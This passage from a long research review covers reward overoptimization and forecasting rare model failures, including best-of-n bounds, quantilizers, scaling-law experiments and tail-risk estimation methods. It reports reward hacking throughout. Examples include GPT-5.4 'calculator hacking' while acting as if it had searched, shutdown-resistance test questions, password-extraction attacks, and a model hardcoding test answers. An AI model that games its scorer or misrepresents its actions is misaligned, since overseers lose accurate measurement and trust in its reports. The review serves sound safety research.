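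Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that the next input will show any new behavior, and using that estimate as an upper limit on the chance of a new vulnerability. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that 300 hours of fuzzing without a discovery is weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities remain, partly because the statistics assume that program outputs are independent, and they aren't.

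### A guarantee that holds for larger budgets

One guarantee holds even for search budgets nobody has tested. Best-of-n can return an output from a given set only if at least one of the n draws falls in that set, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability for a single draw. If a model writes a catastrophic output once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 returns one at most once in a million searches.

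Unlike the theorems about tails, this holds for any scorer, even one designed to pick the worst output available. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact factor for continuous scores, n · F^(n−1), where F is the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than the given output. The factor approaches n only for the highest-scoring outputs.

The bound also applies to measured searches. Taking the best of 1,000 draws gives the same result as splitting them into ten groups of 100, taking the winner of each group, and then taking the best of the ten winners. So if exploits win 0.1% of best-of-100 searches, they win at most 1% of best-of-1,000 searches with the same model and scorer.

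This bound does extrapolate from a weak optimizer to a stronger one, but it is only useful for rare failures. In Yu and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, 28.5% of the selected answers were wrong at 512 samples. The bound for 1,024 samples is 57%, and at about 1,800 samples it reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, 2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large, so the bound limits how fast performance declines but doesn't prevent the decline.

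The developer also needs an estimate of the exploit's probability in a single draw, to multiply by n. If m single draws contain no exploit, that probability is below 3/m, and the limit for best-of-n is 3n/m. This stays under 5% only up to n = m/60, which is essentially the earlier limit. The guarantee is more useful when the developer has some other reason to trust the model's ordinary outputs.

### Quantilizers

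Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a kind of agent around this limit. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Best-of-n has the same limit on how much more likely an action can become as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit gets a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer.

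The guarantee that limits a quantilizer's expected harm assumes that the proxy's hidden errors are mostly harmful. If the base distribution also has large hidden benefits, these may offset its hidden harms on average, and a quantilizer might select the harms without the benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

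Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the proxy was easy to exploit. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. RL agents exploited the proxy in all three and got low true scores, and the quantilizers did better. The 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

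*Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that the base distribution should be one we can sample many times without ever getting a bad output, and that nobody knows how to write one down explicitly. A model trained on human actions is the natural substitute, though its rare outputs may be quite unlike anything a person would do. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". In the single-exploit calculation, too, performance can improve up to the budget at which the exploit starts to win.

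Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers do badly in repeated games. This is because the increases in probability multiply across steps. Suppose an exploit needs ten unlikely steps in a row. Choosing the best of ten complete attempts makes the exploit at most ten times as likely, but drawing ten options at every step and keeping the best each time can make it up to 10^10 times as likely. An agent that searches at each step can therefore optimize much harder than one that chooses once among the same number of options.

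### Why reinforcement learning and new models escape the bound

The factor of n applies only while the underlying model stays the same, and RL changes the model. Beirami and colleagues give the formula for the best possible result of RL with a KL penalty. It multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one.

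If a one-in-a-million exploit has a reward of 1 and every other output has a reward of 0, the optimal model with β at 0.1 uses the exploit 2.2% of the time. With β at 0.05, it does so 99.8% of the time. Best-of-n would need about 6 million draws per answer to match that rate. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* makes the general point that the guarantee depends on the largest factor by which any action's probability can rise, and here that factor does not depend on the number of samples drawn.

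The formula describes an optimum, but training may never find the exploit. RL can even make a model's behavior less varied. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical RL training, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. A similar shift would make common exploits more common and could make some rare ones rarer.

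A new model has its own value of p, and the old model's value does not bound it. Even a new prompt can change p, which may be why Smith's second pool of DNA programs never included the faulty one. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million per attempt for the old model and one in 100 for its successor, 100 attempts with the successor have the same 63% chance of finding it as a million with the old model.

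## Experiments that extend one search method to larger budgets

The calculations in the last section require the probability of producing an exploit, which is unknown for exploits that nobody has found. Developers can instead run a search at several budgets, plot the true objective against budget, and extrapolate the curve to larger budgets. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this kind, and most later ones copy their design.

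### The original experiment

Collecting human ratings for every point on a curve would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold score instead. For each pair of answers to the same instruction, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and RL in others, and scored the results with the gold model.

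Gold scores are measured in standard deviations, with the unoptimized model's average set to 0. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. More training data also raised them, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons, because proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance.

### Two formulas

The curves had a simple form when Gao and colleagues plotted them against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gold score was

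R = d(α − βd)

and for RL it was

R = d(α − β log d)

They found both formulas by trying out different forms on their data. In each, α mostly governs the early improvement and β the later decline. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n it is at d = α/2β, with a gold score of α²/4β. For RL it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β times that distance. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is its position.)

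The example in the table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for RL.

| KL (nats) | Samples for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | −0.53 | 0.90 |
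| 50 | 1.4 × 10^22 | −5.4 | 0.77 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at 147 samples. A developer who stopped at 1,000 samples would have seen the score fall only 5% from that peak, but by 24 million samples the search does no better than a single draw. The RL curve rises more slowly, peaks at about 20 nats and doesn't return to zero until 148 nats.

In the real data, the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. Both best-of-n coefficients were roughly linear in the logarithm of the parameter count. For RL, a single α worked for every proxy, and only β had to change. These trends make it possible to predict the peak gold score for a proxy size that nobody has trained.

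The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look completely different. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the winning answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 samples, the winner was an answer about a tornado (−0.34), then one about a bore hole (0.27). At 30,000 samples, it was one about a pothole (0.55). The example also shows a weakness of the gold model, which scored the pothole above the sponge.

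### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula when they had seen data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the search up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is good evidence that measurements at one budget can predict results at a larger one, because the researchers could not have adjusted the formula to fit the new data.

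But taking 60 times as many samples increased d, the distance the formula uses, by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7, so reaching 50 nats would take about 10^22 samples per question. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used about 700 GPU-hours to draw and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. At that rate, reaching 50 nats for the same prompts would take nearly 10^21 GPU-hours, which makes it infeasible to test the formula there with best-of-n.

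The test could also have missed a rare exploit. With 60,000 samples per search, an exploit that occurs on average once in ten million samples would be selected in at most 0.6% of searches, which would barely change the average.

The RL formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the low-KL part of their runs and compared its predictions with the rest, but they had chosen it partly because the alternatives extrapolated worse, so this comparison isn't an independent test. One alternative replaced log d with log(1 + d), which avoids the chosen formula's unrealistic infinite slope at zero but extrapolated substantially worse.

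### What did not extrapolate

The proxy score was surprisingly harder to predict than the gold score, even though it is easier to measure. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it. When they fitted the forms they had used for the gold score and extended them to higher KL, the predictions were systematically too low for both best-of-n and RL. A developer who relied on them would underestimate the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

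The coefficients also don't carry over from one method to the other. In best-of-n, KL grows with the logarithm of n. In RL without a KL penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, since each step starts from the already changed model. Some of this growth may come from changes that affect neither score, such as a drift towards different phrasing. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, but RL still starts with a larger gap between the two scores and reaches a higher peak gold score.

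Adding a KL penalty to RL raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

They also suggest that deliberate manipulation of the proxy, which their models were too weak to attempt, could involve phase changes that break the trend. The experiment doesn't cover the difference between the gold model and what people actually want, which is a second source of overoptimization.

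### Whether larger policies peak sooner

The comparison most relevant to stronger optimizers is between policies (the models being optimized) of different sizes. Gao and colleagues compared a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. The researchers expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This held with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one.

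Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes, one only five times the other, can't establish a trend. Later work has still relied on the finding. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it to justify its choice of policy.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the finding with three larger models, of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They learned to answer medical questions, and a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) decided which checklist items each answer satisfied. A reference panel rechecked these decisions. As training went on, the share of newly credited items that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. The panel's scores peaked at step 250 for the 7B model, step 200 for the 14B model and step 400 for the 32B model. By the end of training, they had fallen less than 2% from their peaks.

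In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the opposite in one setting. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge model picked the better one, and an update made that story more likely. With a judge that wrote out its reasoning first, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at around step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at about step 130. This conflicts with Gao's experiment, where the larger policy covered less KL per step and so would have peaked later in steps, if anything.

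With a judge that gave only a verdict, however, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450 and reached the highest gold rating in the study. The larger policy may have found weaknesses in the reasoning judge that the verdict-only judge didn't have. Raychev and colleagues say larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data don't establish the mechanism.

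In other experiments, model size had no consistent effect. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a form of RL that encourages varied outputs instead of penalizing distance from the original model. A model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimized at a KL that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion or 6.9 billion. Raising the learning rate tenfold also turned a stable run into an overoptimized one. Knowing a safe KL limit for one model therefore gives a developer little information about the limit for another, even in the same family.

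### Noisy labels and ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with openly available models, including a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. They extended best-of-n to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats). When the proxy's training labels were all correct, the decline in gold score was hard to observe. It appeared when they flipped 25% of the labels, which is about how often human raters disagree. Measuring with clean labels could therefore make a larger search seem safe when it isn't.

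They also trained five proxies on identical data, varying only the random seed. The proxy with the most error on held-out comparisons showed no overoptimization, while others with less error did. Gao and colleagues had hypothesized that proxies with equal error would be equally robust, and had found weak support for this. Raychev and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with that hypothesis. An earlier checkpoint of one of their judges agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of held-out pairs and trained better policies than a later checkpoint that agreed on 82.3%. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the standard test of a proxy, is therefore a poor guide to how far the proxy can be optimized before the gold score starts to fall.

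Coste and colleagues then combined the five proxies into an ensemble. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the proxies disagreed, removed the observed decline in best-of-n. Averaging the scores was not enough when the labels were noisy. In RL, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated the rest. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. Some ensemble runs continued for 10,000 steps without collapsing.

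*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall with another model family, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. An ensemble again helped. But taking the lowest score protects against an exploit only if at least one proxy doesn't overrate it. Proxies trained on the same data can share errors, and a larger search is more likely to find an output that all five overrate. Yu and colleagues cite other work in which ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

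### Training without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same curves in methods that have no separate proxy to optimize. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and the related methods IPO and SLiC train a language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their true objective was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

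Performance still rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. With loose limits on KL, many runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

The decline has a different explanation here, because a finite set of preferences doesn't determine how likely the model should make answers outside it. In Rafailov and colleagues' example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A model that splits its answers evenly between the two minimizes the loss, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated.

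Gao's RL formula fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data don't determine how the curve continues. For example, between 4 and 36 nats, an RL curve that peaks at d = 4 with a score of 1 differs by less than 0.03 from a quadratic in d with the same peak and the same curvature at that peak. At 144 nats, the RL formula gives −0.3 and the quadratic gives −1.0.

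The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was the most robust, with little or no decline under IPO. This is compatible with Gao's policy-size result because the language model in direct methods is also its own reward model, so a larger one is both a stronger optimizer and a better proxy.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also applied Gao's formula to direct methods, with a learned gold model as the judge. It proposes a variant of DPO that reweights the training examples to match what the current model would write. When the settings allowed larger updates, KL and the win rate rose together, and the win rate reached about 92%. So the best KL also depends on the training method.

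### Newer models and larger gold models

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of data used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this question using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew up to n = 8,192 samples per prompt (8 nats) and varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score across all values of n was nearly linear in √(log M).

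For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation, but a straight line in log M explained 99.0%. The straight line predicts that another 500-fold increase in data would add as much to the peak as the first one did, while the √(log M) rule predicts that it would add about 77% as much.

Aouad and colleagues also offer an explanation for the early rise in Gao's curves. They prove that if true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, K nats of optimization can raise the average by at most σ√(2K), which matches the rise with √KL that Gao and colleagues measured. A second limit, which depends on M, caps the gain. But the theory doesn't explain the later decline, because the proxy in their matching construction is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimizing such a proxy never lowers the expected true score.

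The same proof works in the other direction, so the average can't fall by more than σ√(2K) either. The best-of-n formula contradicts this bound at very high KL, because its predicted loss grows in proportion to KL. With the coefficients from the table, the predicted loss crosses the bound at about 93 nats. Gao and colleagues interpreted their β term as implying an unbounded loss as KL increases, but if gold scores are normally distributed, the formula must stop being accurate by that point.

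The peak can also come very early. *APLOT* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 policies with 3 and 7 billion parameters and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model for the gold score. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the gold score stopped improving or declined beyond about 2 nats, or about 20 samples, with several standard proxies. With proxies trained by the paper's own method, it rose steadily over the whole measured range.

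The pattern also appears in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied best-of-n to these models and found that larger searches increasingly picked candidates whose predicted scores were too high. A softer rule, which favors high-scoring candidates without always taking the top one, helped only modestly at 75 samples. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of the safety constraints.

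Nearly all of these studies treat a learned model's score as the truth, but a strong enough optimizer could exploit that model too. Raychev and colleagues found a possible sign of this in one of their best-performing settings, where 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. They also had a different judge model compare stories from policies trained with the verdict-only judges and with the reasoning judges. The gold model had clearly favored the verdict-only policies, but the new judge preferred their stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

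## Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The curves in the last section are averages over many questions, so an exploit that appears on only a few may not show up in them. Jones and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, developed a method for forecasting such rare failures. Suppose a chatbot produces no bad outputs on a test of 1,000 queries and will then receive 100,000 more of the same kind. The method can still forecast how likely the worst of those 100,000 queries is to produce a bad output.

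### Fitting a line to the worst queries

The forecast relies on near misses. A model may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once, so each query has some probability p of producing the bad output. A single reply is either bad or not, but p measures how close the query comes to causing a failure. The method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate p, either by sampling many replies or by computing the probability of one particular bad reply.
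2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and can take any value, so a line through the scores never predicts a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Fit the straight line log S = aψ + b to these ten points, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
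5. To forecast the worst of n queries, find the score at which S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The table shows an invented example. The developer measures the values for one query in 100 and one in 1,000, and takes the remaining values from the line.

| How rare the query is | Score ψ | Probability of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
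| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | −0.14 | 32% |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failures. Yet among 100,000 queries, the one most likely to fail would produce a bad output about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues justify the straight line with extreme value theory, which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample tends to follow one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly linear at high scores. They expect the Gumbel type because a language model's log loss falls predictably with more training, and drawing more queries resembles training for longer.

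This is only an analogy, and the line may not stay straight over the whole forecast. For example, the maximum of normally distributed scores also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but a line through their one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values puts the one-in-a-million value at 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, when the true value is 4.8.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and forecast the highest p in each larger set. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p for the whole test set. This gives typical queries much more influence on the forecast than their own method does.

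In a second experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The queries differed in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

| Experiment | Measure | Line through top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, all set sizes | Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
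| Misuse, all set sizes | Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Misuse, all set sizes | Forecasts within one order of magnitude | 72% | – |
| Misuse, from 900 to 90,000 queries | Forecasts within one order of magnitude | 86% | – |
| Misaligned answers | Average error in the probability itself | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These probabilities tended to be tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

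The misuse figures in the table also use the probability of one fixed bad sentence as a convenient substitute for harm. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, over sets of up to 10,000 queries. When the highest p was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three quarters of the time.

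None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six, twice the longest span tested, although Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

### When the forecast fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. A reply counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the actual value, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. The error did not consistently grow or shrink with model size.

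Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100 test queries, so 44 is a harsh test. A larger sample can also change the direction of the error. For a similar offensive-word score on one small model, the average forecast for a set ten times as large was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to three causes. One is random variation in the ten highest scores, which makes the forecast too high on average. This may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated only 34% of the time. Another cause is a bend in the tail beyond the sample. Because the forecast extends a straight line, it is too high if the scores approach a ceiling and too low if they start to rise faster.

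The remaining cause is a rare kind of query that the test set missed. In one experiment, a model had instructions to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. A deployment set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one attack, but a test set of 44 usually contained none, so the line fitted to it described only ordinary prompts. This is the identification problem again, because the scores on ordinary prompts may contain no information about the scores on attacks.

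They propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast is accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. However, it also turns the forecast error into a proxy that training can exploit. In their first runs on the toxic prompts, the forecast improved greatly, but the trained models answered even ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. The penalty meant to keep them close to the original model had been applied to the wrong token. A gentler version with a corrected penalty reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and nearly all replies stayed normal.

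### Estimating one rare behavior

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, works on the related problem of estimating the probability of a specified behavior that is too rare to find by ordinary sampling. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports tests of several methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. The methods were used to estimate how often random text would make the model output a particular token. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

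One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a modified distribution in which the behavior is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the behavior has a probability of one in a million, and the modified distribution makes every input that triggers it 500,000 times as likely. Half the samples now trigger it, but each counts for only 1/500,000, so the estimate is still one in a million.

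The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the behavior. It needs no example of the behavior. Importance sampling did better in these tests, but ARC is more interested in activation extrapolation because some triggers are too hard to find. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code, no feasible search can find an input with a chosen hash. But treating the code as random gives the probability of getting that hash, 1 in 2^256. A method like this could in principle account for exploits that only a much stronger optimizer would find.

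ARC's ranking of the two approaches also depends on how it scored them. Before comparing the estimates, ARC adjusted them with constants learned from the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced this adjustment with a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero, which importance sampling often gives for the rarest events. Their own activation-based method was usually best when the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When it penalized underestimates much more, ARC's activation method could do best, because that method tends to overestimate.

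ARC's more recent *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that does this for simple networks with random weights, but the method doesn't yet cover trained language models.

### Using a less safe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to complete replies. They altered a model's activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the results. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

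Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change p by several orders of magnitude. For one question, the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 paraphrases. A test with one wording per question can therefore miss most of the risk. They then used their estimates to predict the worst case on unseen queries, and the predictions were good. But the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split put paraphrases of the same questions in both.

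Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, interpolate between two versions of a model. They used Qwen 3 4B and a copy without its tendency to refuse. At every token, they mixed the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each possible next token:

mixed logits = α · original + (1 − α) · unsafe copy

At α = 0 the mixture is the unsafe copy, and at α = 1 it is the original model. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate was roughly linear in α. For example, if the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6, extending the line gives a rate of one in a million at α = 1. A developer can estimate the two higher rates from a few hundred replies in total.

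To test this, Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that produced no compliance in 100 replies and tried to identify which would produce some in 100,000. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it beat importance sampling. This result is about how well the method separates the prompts, not how accurately it estimates each probability. They acknowledge that the straight line may not hold elsewhere, and that the method needs a second model in which the behavior is common. A developer wouldn't know which second model to use for an exploit that nobody has discovered.

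*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often a model gives extreme replies, using only the replies themselves. The method starts with random prompts, keeps the ones with the most extreme replies, creates variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, five rounds reach the most extreme one in 100,000. With as few as 200 replies, the paper estimates how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The probabilities apply to artificial prompts, so they aren't rates for real users.

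This approach works when severity increases gradually, as length does. If an exploit got no reward until its last step was correct, the search would have no partial successes to build on.

### Which assumptions a stronger optimizer breaks

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that the model stays the same, later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and users don't adapt to the model's replies. They also assume that the test set already shows the shape of the tail. If the search budget grows but the model and the source of queries stay the same, only the assumption about the tail is at risk.

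Adaptive users change the distribution of queries, and Schwarzer and Niekum offer a correction for limited changes. If queries above any high score are at most ρ times as common in the new distribution, the developer can forecast for ρn queries instead of n. For example, suppose an attacker writes 100 queries each time and sends only the most dangerous one. This best-of-100 selection makes any set of queries at most 100 times as likely, so the developer should forecast for 100n queries.

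Nobody knows ρ for a more inventive attacker. KL divergence can't replace it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL and still differ by any chosen amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is large enough.

A more capable optimizer can also have a different line. Jones and colleagues compared queries written by Claude 3.5 Haiku with queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable and more expensive model. In one example, Sonnet's worst query was more dangerous than Haiku's, and the danger rose faster with the number of queries. Extending Haiku's line would have underestimated the danger from Sonnet, so the forecast needed a sample from each model. Forecasts from those samples correctly identified the better model for a fixed budget in 63% of cases, while always picking the model that won more often was correct in 54%. When the two options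 differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

RL and new releases change the model that answers the queries, which can change every p. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI address this by testing the new model before release. They take real conversations with its predecessor, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures.

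Across three GPT-5-series releases, most predicted rates of misbehavior were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

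But these models were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities. Simulating a million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, but this would not help if the failure depends on a new ability that the model would have little reason to use in the old conversations.

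## More search compared with a more capable searcher

Searching harder with one model may never reveal failures that depend on an ability only its successor has. Suppose a weak model produces a particular exploit once in a trillion attempts. A developer who draws a million samples has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. If a stronger model produces the same exploit once in 100 attempts, 300 samples have a 95% chance of including it.

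The million samples from the weak model can't predict the stronger model's rate. They would almost certainly look the same if the weak model's rate were 10^−12, 10^−30 or zero, and the stronger model's rate could be 1% in any of these cases.

The weak model's lower price per attempt doesn't make up for such a gap either. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent with the weak model and a dollar with the strong one, finding the exploit costs an average of $1 billion with the weak model and $100 with the strong one.

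### Why small improvements can have large effects

A factor of 10 billion doesn't require an enormous difference in ability. Suppose the exploit takes six steps in a row, and the score doesn't rise until all six are in place. For simplicity, assume the model has the same chance of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of the whole exploit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1 trillion |
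| 5% | 1 in 64 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 20% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 46% | 1 in 100 |
| 80% | 1 in 4 |

With m steps and a chance q of getting each one right, the search needs 1/q^m attempts on average, which grows exponentially with m. At q = 10%, each additional step requires ten times as many attempts.

The amount of extra search needed to match a more capable model also depends on the length of the exploit, even for the same two models. Doubling q makes a one-step exploit twice as common, a six-step exploit 64 times as common, and a ten-step exploit about 1,000 times as common. A developer who estimates this amount from short exploits will badly underestimate how often the better model finds long ones.

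If the developer already knows the six steps, they can still estimate the one-in-a-trillion figure fairly well by testing each step separately and multiplying the six success rates. At q = 1%, testing a step 10,000 times would give about 100 successes. This doesn't work for an exploit that nobody has thought of, because its steps can't be listed.

### When brute search is enough

Besides combining steps, a more capable optimizer may work out how the score is computed. If it infers that a test suite checks only five fixed inputs, it can write a program that just stores the five expected answers.

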